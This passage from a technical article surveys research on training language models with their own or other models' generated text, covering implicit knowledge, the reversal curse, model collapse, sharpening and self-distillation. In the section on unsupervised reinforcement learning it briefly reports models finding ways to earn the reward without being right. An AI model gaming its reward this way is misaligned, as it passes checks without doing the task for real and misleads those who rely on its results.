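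Kim and colleagues then trained students on generated text. They sampled text from a teacher without any prompt, mixed it with the original 200 million tokens and trained a new model from scratch. (Training on generated text alone raises separate problems.)

| Model or ensemble | Loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Best single model with 300 million parameters | 3.57 |
| Estimated limit for ever larger single models | 3.43 |
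| Ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models | 3.32 |
| One 300-million-parameter student of that ensemble | 3.36 |

The student kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage with an eighth as many parameters. When the teacher was a single model with 300 million parameters, a student of the same size still outperformed it and roughly matched the estimated limit of 3.43. Kim and colleagues cite a theory that such a student in effect combines its teacher with a second, freshly initialized model.

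They estimate that the best combination of these methods could make 200 million tokens as useful as 5.17 times as much text under the standard method. This estimate extrapolates to unlimited model and ensemble sizes. The best ensemble they trained, with five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, performed as well as the standard method would with 3.75 times as much text. These multiples measure only performance, since the ensemble contains no facts that the 200 million tokens lacked.

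### How to recognize an informational gain

A gain is statistical if a better method could have achieved it with the original data, and informational if no method could have. In simple problems, one can calculate the boundary. Suppose the effect of fertilizer varies from farm to farm, following a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and each farmer has four plots like those above. Then no method that uses only a farmer's own results can have an average squared error below 0.5 across farms. If generated data reduced the error to 0.3, they would have to contain information from elsewhere, such as other farms.

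Nobody knows the corresponding limit for predicting web text, but a developer could test whether facts that cannot be deduced transfer from generator to student. The developer could invent a thousand people, give each a random six-digit telephone number, and add the list to the generator's training data but not to the student's. No method can guess a given number from the student's own data with better than a one-in-a-million chance. If the student learns many of the numbers from generated text, the gain must be informational. The planted canaries in privacy research work in much the same way.

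Another approach is to improve the learner and see whether the gain from generated text remains. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) estimated the loss of an unlimited ensemble of 300-million-parameter models. It was 3.31 for models trained only on real text and 3.32 for students of a model their own size. The students' advantage disappeared, as one would expect if it came from the same averaging that an ensemble does.

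Rephrasing gave a different result. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a larger model trained on far more text, rewrote the web pages in the style of Wikipedia, and training on both the originals and the rewrites lowered the estimated limit by at least 0.12. Some of this gain may be informational, since Llama has learned many things that the 200 million tokens don't contain. But the test cannot rule out a statistical explanation, because rewriting may help a model in a way that an ensemble doesn't.

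At least part of the benefit of rephrasing depends on how the text is arranged for training. With 32 rewrites per page, training on them as separate documents worked as well as having 1.48 times as much real text. Joining each page and its rewrites into one long document raised this to 1.64 times. The wording was the same in both cases, so the additional gain came from the arrangement rather than from new information.

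A stricter test would use a generator trained only on the student's own data. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) came close in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*. They pretrained a model on 5 billion tokens of web text and had it rewrite that text as tutorials, tables, mathematical explanations and question-and-answer lists. Then they trained a new model of the same size on the originals and the rewrites. At every size they tried, up to 3 billion parameters, the new model predicted other text better than the best model trained on the originals alone, even when that model could be trained on them many times.

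The rewriting model did have one outside input, rewrites of 1,000 documents by another company's model, GLM-5.2, which Roberts and colleagues used to teach it to follow instructions. These rewrites totaled 7 million tokens, about 0.14% as many as the 5 billion, so they could have supplied only a little outside knowledge. So the gain was probably mostly statistical, although Roberts and colleagues didn't test whether an ensemble trained on the original text could match it.

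## Can generated text bring out knowledge that was only implicit?

Implicit knowledge is what follows from a model's weights or training data but doesn't appear in its ordinary answers. Generated text can state such knowledge, and a model can learn from training on that text, even if it wrote the text itself. A model can't always use everything in its weights when it answers a question, so the text can help even though it contains nothing that wasn't already in the weights or the prompt.

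Developers generate such text either by giving a model a source document to rewrite or explain, or by giving it only a question or a topic, in which case the facts have to come from its weights. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model whose training data include both kinds of text, some generated from a collection of documents and some from a list of topics.

In both situations, the text is limited to what the weights hold and what the prompt adds. A document in the prompt can add a great deal, so the text can teach new facts even to the model that wrote it. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a group of open-source models, similarly argues that the training data a teacher model helps to produce need not share the teacher's limits. If the prompt contains only a question, the text can contain only what was in the weights. It can still be useful, because models often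 fail to combine facts they have stored separately.

### Two facts stored separately

Suppose a model learned from one web page that Ada is Ben's mother and from another that Ben was born in Cork. Ben is her only child. The model answers correctly when asked who Ada's child is or where Ben was born, but when asked where Ada's child was born, it names the wrong town.

To answer that question directly, the model has to get from Ada to Ben and from Ben to Cork without writing anything down. It is easier in steps:

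1. The model writes "Ada is Ben's mother."
2. Ben's name is now in the text, so "Ben was born in Cork" becomes a probable continuation.
3. With both facts in front of it, the model writes "So Ada's child was born in Cork." Language models are generally much better at combining facts in the text they are reading than facts in their weights.
4. A developer trains the model on this text. The training makes the conclusion more probable, so the model can later give it without the intermediate steps.

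If 1,024 towns were equally likely beforehand, the birthplace, W, is worth 10 bits. The original weights θ contain all 10, since the two facts together determine the answer, but the model's direct answer A contains almost none. Let θ′ be the weights after training on the text, and A′ the new direct answer. Then W → θ → θ′ → A′ is a Markov chain, so

I(W;A′) ≤ I(W;θ′) ≤ I(W;θ) = 10 bits

The inequality doesn't prevent I(W;A′) from being greater than I(W;A). Here the information in the direct answer rises from about 0 to 10 bits, while the weights contain no more information about the birthplace than before. (For a reader who can only answer in one step, the V-information has increased.)

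Training a model on its own text cannot increase I(W;θ), the information its parameters carry about W, but it can increase how much of that information appears in the answers users see. People who argue that a model can't learn from its own text confuse these two quantities.

### The reversal curse

In the best-known example of implicit knowledge, which involves only one fact, a model trained on "A is B" often can't answer questions that require "B is A". *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this with invented celebrities, using training sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". GPT-4 wrote the names and descriptions, and the researchers paired them at random, so a model couldn't know the pairs from earlier training. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) reports that when the model was given a description, it was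 no more likely to produce the right name than random words.

The weights still contain the answer. Someone could find it by asking the model to describe each celebrity on a list until it described one as the director of "A Journey Through Time". Asking for the name directly is harder because training made the description more probable after the name, but not the name after the description.

The direction also matters in the example of Ada and Ben. If the first web page had said "Ben's mother is Ada", the model might well have failed at the first step, because it would have had to recall Ben when given Ada.

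The severity of the problem depends on the training method. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama, which learns by predicting the next token, with GLM, which learns by filling in missing passages. On one reversal task, GLM got about 80% right and Llama got 0%. A different fine-tuning method raised Llama's score by about 70 percentage points. So the information was in the training data, but Llama's usual training method didn't make it available in both directions.

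Very simple generated text also helps. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on ordinary text plus copies in which a program had reversed the word order but left names and some other phrases intact. The copies add no information about the world, but models trained with them did far better on reversal tasks than standard models trained with the same amount of computation. They also did better on standard tasks when both kinds of model had the same amount of original text.

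Golovneva and colleagues report that the problem persists even with trillions of training tokens. They attribute this to Zipf's law, the tendency for a few things to come up very often and most things rarely. A rare fact may appear in only one direction in a model's training data.

### Reasoning about facts in the weights

In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) tested whether a model can learn to write out what it knows and combine it. They first trained Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on 7,140 documents about categories with made-up names. The documents stated facts of the form "dogs are a type of mammal" and "mammals are warm-blooded", and the model later had to work out the equivalent of "dogs are warm-blooded". Another model wrote a few examples of suitable reasoning. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward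 Gemini for correct answers after it had reasoned in writing.

On questions that required combining two facts, the model did about as well as one that had all the documents in its prompt. However, the rewards could have supplied some of the answers. To check this, the researchers also trained the model on documents about a second set of categories, with no reasoning examples or rewards for those categories. It did about as well on the second set, so the rewards must have taught it a way to use stored facts, not only the facts themselves. This is strong evidence that written reasoning can bring out implicit knowledge.

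They compared this method with training on conclusions that a model had written with all the documents in its context. Training on those conclusions did no better than ordinary fine-tuning on the second set of categories, for which no conclusions had been generated. Training on the sentence about Ada's child may therefore store that conclusion without making the model better at working out where other people's children were born.

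Reversals remained difficult. In a version of the celebrity test, ordinary fine-tuning failed even when the model had 16 attempts at each question. The reasoning model sometimes succeeded by recalling one celebrity after another and checking each against the description. When looking for a free-diver who had swum with the Kraken, it rejected an architect, a hoverboard racer and a novelist, among others. Each check goes from name to description, the direction the model had learned. But the checks were often unreliable, and the method fails if the right name never comes up. Even with many attempts, the reasoning model did much worse than a model that had the documents in its prompt.

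### Answers that a model recognizes but doesn't give

Models can also fail to give an answer that they can distinguish from wrong ones. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define a model's knowledge of a fact by how well a score computed from the model separates right answers from wrong ones:

K = share of right–wrong pairs in which the right answer gets the higher score

They compared scores based on the model's output probabilities with scores from a probe, a simple classifier whose input is the numbers the model computes internally while processing a question and a possible answer. They trained the probe on other questions, so its training didn't give it the answers to the test questions.

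Gekhman and colleagues illustrate the scores with the question of which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its name with a BMW engine. They pair each of two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", with each of four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs. The model Gemma 2 gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. Its probabilities ranked the right answer higher in three of the eight pairs, so K was 3/8. The probe's scores did so in all eight, for a K of 8/8, even though the model never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 samples.

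Gekhman and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. On average, K was 40% higher with the probe than with the best score based on output probabilities. The difference was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never gave it in 1,000 samples. Under stricter conditions, which also required the model to give the right answer a probability below 1%, the figure was 7.2%.

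Asking those questions again and training on the answers is unlikely to help, because the right answer almost never appears. In the experiment, the researchers had to add it to the candidates by hand. Choosing the sampled answer that the probe scored highest raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have been 32.0% if the candidates had always included the right answer. Better prompts or written reasoning might bring out some of these answers, but sampling more probably wouldn't bring out many.

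### Gene terms that a model half knew

Further training can bring out facts that a model gives only occasionally. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, studied the Gene Ontology, a catalogue that gives each of 39,354 biological terms a number (mitochondrion is GO:0005739). They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 400 terms and their numbers, then tested it on 379 other terms that it had initially got wrong.

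Before training, they sampled 50 answers for each term and counted the model as having latent knowledge of a term if at least one answer was right. Over 20 passes through the training data, 22 of the 379 untrained terms (5.8%) became correct at some point. Most of this improvement was among the 40 or so terms with latent knowledge, and there was almost none among the other 338. After adjusting for how often the terms and numbers appeared in the biomedical literature, terms with latent knowledge became correct at nearly 14 times the rate of the others. This estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 42.6) because so few terms changed.

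The training text came from the ontology, not a generator, so this is only indirect evidence about generated text. It suggests that training on related facts can strengthen an association a model already has, but rarely supplies one it lacks.

The training also introduced errors. Of the 43 Gene Ontology terms the model got right at the start, it got 24 wrong at some point during training. Terms outside the training set were much more likely to be affected. Training that brings out some facts may therefore cause the loss of others, unless the training text also covers those the model already gets right.

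### Writing about a document from many angles

A generator doesn't have to remember a source document that is in its prompt. Yang (2026) used this approach in *Continually Self-Improving AI* to teach Llama 3 8B the contents of 265 articles and short books, about 1.3 million tokens. GPT-4 listed the people, places and ideas in each document. Then, with the document in its prompt, it wrote about how pairs and groups of three of them were related. This produced 455 million tokens. Yang calls training on such text synthetic continued pretraining.

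The test was 4,609 multiple-choice questions with four options each.

| Model | Documents available during the test? | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | No | 39.5% |
| Llama 3 8B after training on the generated text | No | 56.2% |
| GPT-4 | No | 51.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes, through a search system | 60.4% |
| Llama 3 8B after training on the generated text | Yes, through a search system | 62.6% |

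Training on the generated text gave Llama about 80% of the improvement it got from being able to search the documents. Training on the original documents alone made it slightly worse. Simple paraphrases helped, but much less than text about relationships.

Llama was trained on text that GPT-4 wrote, yet it did better than GPT-4 did without the documents. This is possible because GPT-4 had the documents in its prompts when it wrote the text.

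GPT-4 could also have added knowledge of its own. To test this, Yang repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a generator much weaker than GPT-4 and about as capable as the student. Accuracy was lower for a given amount of text, but it rose at the same rate as more text was added. With 334 million generated tokens, the student still outperformed GPT-4 without the documents. So most of the benefit probably came from how the text presented the documents' contents rather than from GPT-4's superior knowledge.

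### How far a model can get by connecting facts

Yang explains the improvement with a model that scales up the two-fact example. In the model, documents state direct links between some pairs of entities, such as Ada and Ben or Ben and Cork. A student memorizes every link it reads but draws no conclusions. The generator repeatedly picks two entities at random, looks for a chain of links between them, and writes out the connections if it finds one, and the student memorizes those too.

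Suppose each entity has λ outgoing links on average, to entities chosen at random. Let ρ be the probability that the chains starting from an entity soon die out. In a very large collection, ρ is the smallest solution of

ρ = e^(λ(ρ−1))

For a chain to connect one entity to another, the chains leading out of the first must not die out, and neither must the chains leading back from the second. The probability of both is about

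C = (1 − ρ)²

With 1,000 entities, the formula gives these approximate results:

| Average links per entity | Pairs linked in the documents | Pairs that the student can eventually learn |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.12% | 10% |
| 1.5 | 0.15% | 34% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 63% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 88% |

With two links per entity, the student can eventually learn roughly 300 times as many connections as the documents state, all of which follow from the documents. Generating more text cannot connect the remaining 37% of pairs, because no chain of links joins the two entities in each pair.

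This model is very simplified, since many chains of real facts don't lead to a useful conclusion. Its predicted curve closely fits the growth in Llama's accuracy, but the curve is flexible enough that a good fit is only weak evidence for the explanation.

### Rephrasing instead of repeating

Even paraphrases can be better training data than repeated copies of the original. *Kimi K2* (2025), by the Kimi Team at Moonshot AI, compared three ways of training an early version of the model on encyclopedia text by measuring accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

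| Training text | Passes through the text | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| The original | 10 | 23.76% |
| One paraphrase | 10 | 27.39% |
| Ten different paraphrases | 1 | 28.94% |

In the first two cases the model was trained on the same wording ten times, and in the third on ten different wordings once each. A likely explanation is that training on several wordings of a fact lets the model recall it in response to more kinds of question, whereas repetition mainly strengthens one wording. The model that wrote the paraphrases could have added facts of its own, but the Kimi Team checked whether each paraphrase matched its source in meaning, which makes large additions less likely.

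These results come from one early version of one model, and most of the benefit came from the first paraphrase. When the team extended the method to other large collections, it rephrased each one at most twice. The report lists factual errors and invented details among the remaining problems.

### Generating related documents

In Yang's first experiment, the generators had already learned from far more text than the 265 documents. A second method, synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, uses a generator trained on the same collection of documents as the student. A program finds pairs of similar documents in the collection, such as a research paper and some code that implements it. The developer trains a model to write one document of a pair when given the other, then uses it to generate new documents from the whole collection. The student, a new model, trains on both the real and generated documents.

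Yang's explanation is that ordinary training treats each document separately and so misses what related documents have in common. To write document d₂ from document d₁, a model has to infer their shared subject, c:

P(d₂|d₁) = Σ P(d₂|c) · P(c|d₁)

The sum runs over all possible subjects. The new model can then learn these connections from the generated documents, even though it still processes one document at a time.

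Yang compared the method with repeating the real documents 20 times and with training on many more real documents. The models in each row of the table trained on the same total number of tokens, and each score is an average over six question sets.

| Model size and training tokens | Real documents repeated | Generated documents added | Many more real documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, 200 billion tokens | 47.7% | 50.0% | 53.2% |
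| 3 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 55.4% | 56.2% | 57.1% |
| 6 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 58.3% | 59.6% | 60.6% |

The generated documents gave an improvement of only 0.8 to 2.3 percentage points, which was between 42% and 58% of the improvement from more real documents. The only outside source of information was a small existing model that Yang used to find similar documents. It could have added some information about which subjects belong together, but little about the facts in the questions.

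The improvement may not have come entirely from connections between documents. Repeating text 20 times isn't the best way to use a limited collection, and Kim and colleagues got large improvements from stronger weight decay and from ensembles. Some of Yang's improvement may similarly be statistical. Yang attributes the improvement to current models' failure to connect related documents by themselves, and suggests that a better design might not need the generated text.

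### Wrong conclusions and missing facts

Training on generated text stores wrong conclusions as readily as right ones. If the model incorrectly recalls Ben's birthplace as Cardiff, it will generate the sentence that Ada's child was born in Cardiff, and training will make that sentence more probable. Errors are more likely when a conclusion depends on more facts. If a model has an independent 90% chance of recalling each fact correctly, it has an 81% chance of recalling two facts correctly and a 59% chance of recalling five correctly.

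A model can also draw a false conclusion from facts that it recalls correctly. It may know that platypuses are mammals and that mammals generally give birth to live young, and conclude that platypuses do too. (They lay eggs.)

Keeping the source in the prompt reduces errors but doesn't eliminate them. Yang and colleagues checked 150 sentences from the text GPT-4 wrote about the articles and books. About half were matters of interpretation, and the source supported 94% of the rest. The documents from synthetic bootstrapped pretraining were less reliable, since they were meant to go beyond the document in the prompt. In the smallest experiment, 15.1% contained factual errors, compared with 1.8% of real documents. The rate fell to 6.5% for the largest generator. The models improved on average despite these errors, but a student model could still learn many individual falsehoods.

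Some developers accept this risk. *K2-Horizon* reports that many of its pipelines base generated data on real sources but don't verify the results.

Generated text also cannot supply a fact that no input determines, such as Ben's birth weight if nobody recorded it. Similarly, a model can't deduce the Gene Ontology's ID numbers, such as the one for mitochondrion, from biology, so each number has to be in its training data or prompt.

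### How to tell implicit knowledge from a lucky guess

A correct statement may be a lucky guess, and lucky guesses become more likely with more attempts. Someone who guesses at random among 1,000 towns has a 63% chance of naming the right one at least once in 1,000 tries. So a single correct answer in a large sample is weak evidence of knowledge, even though the same answer on the first try would be strong evidence.

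A controlled experiment could separate the two. A developer could invent 200 mothers, each with one child, and assign every child a birthplace at random from a list of 1,000 towns. The developer would then train four copies of the same model:

- one on the names of the children and their birthplaces
- one on the names of the children only
- one on the children's birthplaces only, without naming their mothers
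- one on neither

Each model would answer once where each mother's child was born, with no limit on its reasoning. Because the towns were assigned at random, a model that has to guess will be right about one time in 1,000, whichever towns it guesses, and should average about 0.2 correct answers across the 200 questions. If the first model gets 60 right and the others get none or one, the first model must have combined the two facts. Also asking it to answer without reasoning would show how much of this knowledge had been implicit.

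The prompts must not name the towns, and no filter that knows the answers should select the text before the researchers count.

Researchers can't assign real facts at random, so they need another way to allow for popular answers. In the gene experiment, a model that picked numbers uniformly from the ontology would, on average, get about 0.5 terms out of 379 right at least once in 50 samples. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi found about 40, far too many for uniform guessing. But a model that often repeats a few well-known numbers would be right more often for the terms those numbers belong to, and how often a term's number appears in the literature did help predict which terms became correct.

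To correct for this, researchers could compare how often the model gives a number for the right term and for other terms. If the number for mitochondrion appears in 2% of answers about mitochondria and 2% of answers about other terms, it is a popular guess. If it appears in 0.01% of the other answers, the model is 200 times as likely to give it for the right term, which is good evidence that the weights contain the connection.

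A similar check would work for answers that a model recognizes but never gives. Researchers could add a wrong answer that the model also never gives, such as the name of another author, and see how often the probe ranks it first. The probe should rank the right answer first much more often than the wrong one.

The final step is to test whether the knowledge passes into a student, as in the test with invented telephone numbers. Developers could train new copies of the original model on text from each of the four generators in the birthplace experiment, then check whether only the first generator's students answer correctly more than one time in 1,000 when asked directly.

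## Can a model improve on its own text with no outside judge?

The data-processing inequality implies that a model's weights cannot gain information about the world in a closed loop. Li and colleagues go further and describe decline as the predicted outcome. Yet several teams reported in 2026 that models did better on mathematics, science or programming tests after training on their own text, with no teacher, checker or answer key.

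### Perfect copies and small samples

Suppose a model produces texts with distribution Q, and a successor with distribution R trains on unlimited samples from it. The successor's average loss is

average of log₂ 1/R(x) = H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when R = Q. The successor with the lowest loss is therefore an exact copy, which is neither better nor worse than the original. Zenil and colleagues conclude that exact self-imitation gives a model no direction in which to improve.

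Decline comes from finite samples. Let V be the probability that two texts drawn from the model differ, which is a simple measure of diversity. If q_i is the probability of text i, then

V = 1 − Σ q_i²

Now draw N texts and let their frequencies become the next model. Two draws from the new model go back to the same sampled text with probability 1/N, and then they must match. Otherwise they go back to two separate draws from the old model, which differ with probability V. So on average

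V_next = (1 − 1/N) · V

With N = 100 texts per round, about 37% of the diversity remains after 100 rounds, since 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. With a million texts per round, about 99.99% remains.

Rare texts are the most likely to disappear. If the seaside weather generator writes "snow" 1% of the time, a sample of 100 reports has a 37% chance of never mentioning snow, in which case no later model in the chain will write the word. If the rounds continue long enough, only one word remains, and it will be "sun" with probability 80%, the share "sun" started with.

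This calculation covers only a model that copies sample frequencies. A neural network also smooths its data, which can slow the loss or add new errors.

### Replacing data and accumulating it

In 2023 Shumailov and colleagues introduced the term "model collapse" for the degradation they found when successive models train on their predecessors' output. Their best-known account is a 2024 paper in *Nature*. Later work showed that the degradation depends heavily on whether each round's data replace the earlier data or are added to them.

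The difference appears even when estimating an average. Suppose a forester measures a batch of trees and estimates their mean height. A program then generates a batch of imaginary tree heights centered on that estimate, with the correct spread, the forester makes a new estimate, and the process repeats. The table gives the average squared error as a multiple of the error after the first, real batch.

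| What each new estimate uses | Round 1 | Round 10 | Round 100 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the latest generated batch | 1 | 10 | 100 | None |
| Only a new generated batch, larger each round | 1 | 2.9 | 5.2 | None |
| All batches so far, including the real one | 1 | 1.55 | 1.63 | 1.645 |

In the first row, every round adds the same amount of error. In the second, the batch in round t is t times the original size, so the added errors are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and their sum grows without limit. In the third, the new batch is 1/t of the data, so the added errors are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, and their sum never exceeds π²/6.

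*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) describes the same three patterns for linear regression, and *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends the bounded case to other statistical models. *Position* (2025) points out that the share of real data falls towards zero when data accumulate, so a fixed share is enough to prevent collapse but not necessary.

Accumulation only limits the damage. The error in the third row never drops below 1, because the imaginary trees contain no information about the forest beyond what was in the first batch.

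### How much outside data keeps a loop anchored

A loop that keeps receiving new outside data can do better. Zenil and colleagues let P be the true distribution and α_t the share of outside data in round t:

Q_{t+1} = α_t P + (1 − α_t) Q_t

Each round multiplies the gap between the model and P by 1 − α_t. The gap shrinks to zero if the shares α_t sum to infinity, even when the shares shrink towards zero. If the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, 1% of the gap is left after 99 rounds. If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, their sum is finite, and the gap never falls below half its original size.

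With finite samples, Zenil and colleagues add the condition that N_t·α_t, the number of outside texts per round, must also grow without limit. For example, if one round uses 10,000 texts, 100 of them from outside, and a later round uses a million, 1,000 of them from outside, the number of outside texts rises tenfold while their share falls from 1% to 0.1%. Together, the two conditions are enough to remove the error in this simple model, though a real training run might not need to meet both in full.

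### A judge that trained on its own verdicts

Errors can also accumulate because they are all in the same direction. Li and colleagues trained a judge to decide whether answers met a user's requirements, such as concision or a certain format. In one version, the judge inferred the requirements from the conversation, and the researchers trained each new judge on the previous one's verdicts.

The judge accepted a smaller share of the answers each round, until it rejected nearly all of them. The answers stayed the same, so only the judge's standard had changed. Each round's criticisms looked reasonable on their own.

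Li and colleagues explain that random mistakes tend to cancel out over many training examples, while a consistent bias adds up. They mention the case briefly, in unfinished work and without figures, so it isn't clear how often judges drift like this. Still, it shows that a model can go wrong without losing variety, and that nothing inside the loop would detect the error.

### Sharpening

In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) ask how a model can improve by training on its own text, given that it cannot create information. They argue that models are often better at judging answers than at producing them, so a model can act as its own judge and training can store the results, a process they call sharpening.

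Let π(y|x) be the probability that the original model answers question x with y, and let r be a score computed from the model itself. A sharpened model gives the answer with the highest score:

π̂(x) ≈ the y that maximizes r(y|x)

The simplest score is r(y|x) = log π(y|x), so the target is the model's most probable complete answer. That answer can be very hard to find, even though it is easy to compute the probability of a given answer.

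Suppose a model begins an answer with "First" 60% of the time and "Since" 40% of the time. After "First" it has ten equally likely ways to continue, so each of those answers has a probability of 6%. After "Since" it continues one way 90% of the time, so that answer has a probability of 36%. Software that always takes the most probable next word will choose "First" and miss the most probable answer. Ten random samples would include that answer about 99% of the time, and software could then pick it out using the model's own probabilities.

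The training method has three steps:

1. Sample N answers to each question from the original model.
2. Keep the answer with the highest score.
3. Train the model on the answers kept.

After training, the model can give in one attempt the kind of answer that used to take N attempts. If training raises the best answer's probability above one half, choosing the most probable word at each step is guaranteed to find it.

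### How many samples sharpening needs

The method fails if the best answer never turns up. Huang and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient, where y*(x) is the most probable answer to question x:

C = average over questions of 1/π(y*(x)|x)

If the best answer has a probability of 0.5 for half the questions and 0.01 for the rest, C is 51. When an answer has a probability of 0.01, fifty samples will miss it about 61% of the time.

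They prove that the number of samples per question should be roughly C/ε, where ε is the share of questions on which the method may fail. They also prove that, in the worst case, the total number of samples needed grows with C for any method that can only sample answers and look up their probabilities. Methods that explore unusual answers can sometimes avoid this growth.

The experiments sampled 50 answers per question and kept the one to which the model gave the highest probability. This was more accurate than a single random sample for every combination of model and task tested. Compared with always taking the most probable next word, it helped every model on at least one task, but not on all of them. Most of the benefit came from the first 10 or 20 samples.

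Some combinations of model and task got worse with more samples. When a model was weak at a task, such as Llama 3.2 3B on some of the tests, its probabilities were a poor guide to correctness. With GPT-3.5 on school mathematics, the method favored short answers, which have higher probabilities because they contain fewer words. Those answers left out reasoning that the model needed.

Training on the selected answers kept at least part of the benefit. The small model Phi-3.5-mini improved its accuracy by 19% on competition mathematics problems, 12% on logic questions and 2% on school mathematics, compared with always choosing the most probable next word. Mistral 7B gained 9% on the competition problems, with an uncertainty of more than 5. These figures somewhat overstate the gains, because the team chose promising combinations and reported the best point in each training run.

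### Where sharpening stops

Repeated sharpening doesn't add new answers. Suppose each round squares the probabilities of a model's answers and rescales them to add up to 1, as one reinforcement-learning version of the method does. An answer that starts at 40%, with two others at 30% each, rises to 47%, 61% and 83% in three rounds. The ranking of the answers never changes, so the original model determines the end result.

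Whether sharpening helps depends on how often the model's most common answer is right. Suppose that for 70 questions out of 100, the most common answer is right and has a probability of 60%. For the other 30, the most common answer is wrong and the right one has a probability of 20%. The model starts with an accuracy of 48%. Complete sharpening, where it always gives its most common answer, raises this to 70%, but the model now always gets the other 30 questions wrong, when it used to get each of them right 20% of the time.

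He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, compared many ways of rewarding a model for its own confidence or for agreeing with the majority of its answers. They show that all these methods push the model towards its initial preferences. In their experiments, accuracy rose at first and later fell with every method, and how long it rose depended mainly on the starting model.

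The later fall is worse than in the simple example, where accuracy would stay at 70%. He and colleagues attribute it to models finding ways to earn the reward without being right. They could avoid the collapse by using small sets of questions. They also have early evidence that improvement is steadier when the reward comes from checking an answer instead of from confidence in it.

### Programs that nobody ran

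The clearest gain without any selection comes from Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*. They sampled one solution from a model for each of about 10,000 programming problems, then trained the model on those solutions. They removed empty answers and one-line stubs, but never ran the programs or checked whether they were correct.

The table shows the percentage of problems that each model solved in one attempt on LiveCodeBench v6, a programming test.

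| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 12.7 | 16.2 |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | 34.0 | 41.5 |
| Qwen3 30B Instruct | 42.4 | 55.3 |
| Qwen3 4B Thinking | 54.5 | 57.8 |
| Qwen3 30B Thinking | 66.1 | 68.2 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 69.1 | 74.4 |

The result doesn't contradict the theorem about perfect copies. Zhang and colleagues changed the temperature and usually cut off the least probable tokens at each step, so the training text did not follow the model's own distribution. A perfect learner would copy the altered distribution.

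They explain the benefit by distinguishing two kinds of position in a program. At a "lock", only one token is right, but many wrong ones each have a small probability. At a "fork", several tokens could each begin a good solution. A low temperature reduces errors at locks but makes the model try the same approach every time, while a high temperature allows more variety at forks but causes more errors at locks. Training on text with the unlikely tokens removed reduces errors at locks while leaving several choices at forks.

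Small changes in accuracy at locks matter in a long program. If a program has 100 locks and the model gets each one right 99% of the time, it gets them all right 37% of the time. At 99.9% per lock, it gets them all right 90% of the time.

Two other results fit this explanation. The original Qwen3 30B Instruct scored between 41.3% and 43.5% when only its temperature changed, so better sampling settings alone could not produce the gain. The share of hard problems that this model solved at least once in five attempts also rose from 31.1% to 54.1%. A model that had only become more repetitive would not have improved so much with extra attempts.

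In another test, the team sampled at a temperature of 2 without removing any tokens. About 62% of the outputs contained no usable code, and many others turned into gibberish partway through. Training on these outputs still raised the score to 48.1%, as long as the software removed unlikely tokens when the trained model was tested. Correct solutions are therefore very unlikely to have been the main source of the gain.

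Outside information did enter in small ways. People wrote the programming problems, and the team chose the rule for removing tokens and tried many settings. Choosing the best of 100 settings by test score conveys at most 6.6 bits. That is far too little to teach a model programming, but it could be enough to pick a setting that helps rather than one that harms.

### Training on text written without a prompt

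Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, removed the prompts as well, giving each model only the marker that opens a document and letting it write from there. They then trained the model on about 5 million tokens of this text for 40 passes at a very low learning rate. For comparison, they trained other copies on the same amount of ordinary text from a public collection.

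Qwen2.5 0.5B, a small model from Alibaba, improved on tests of reasoning, mathematics and programming. Ordinary text did not produce these gains. Some of the gains were temporary, however. On school mathematics, text sampled at a temperature of 1.25 gave a sharp early improvement that later almost disappeared.

Llama 3.2 1B gained much less under the same procedure. It improved slightly on multiple-choice comprehension tests, where ordinary text often helped as much. It did not improve at mathematics and got worse at programming. Alemohammad and colleagues conclude that this kind of training strengthens abilities a model already has from pretraining.

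They then trained the small Qwen model on text from four generators. Its own text worked best, followed by text from Qwen2.5 7B, a larger related model, and then text from Qwen3 8B, a stronger model with a different training history. Llama's text was the least useful and often made the model worse. Llama didn't benefit from Qwen's text either, so Qwen's text wasn't just better in general.

Neither similarity to the test questions nor the text's average probability under the student model explained the improvement. The team removed passages that overlapped with the tests, and text unrelated to the school mathematics questions worked as well as text that resembled them. At a temperature of 1.25, Qwen's own text and Llama's were almost equally improbable under the Qwen student, but only Qwen's text helped.

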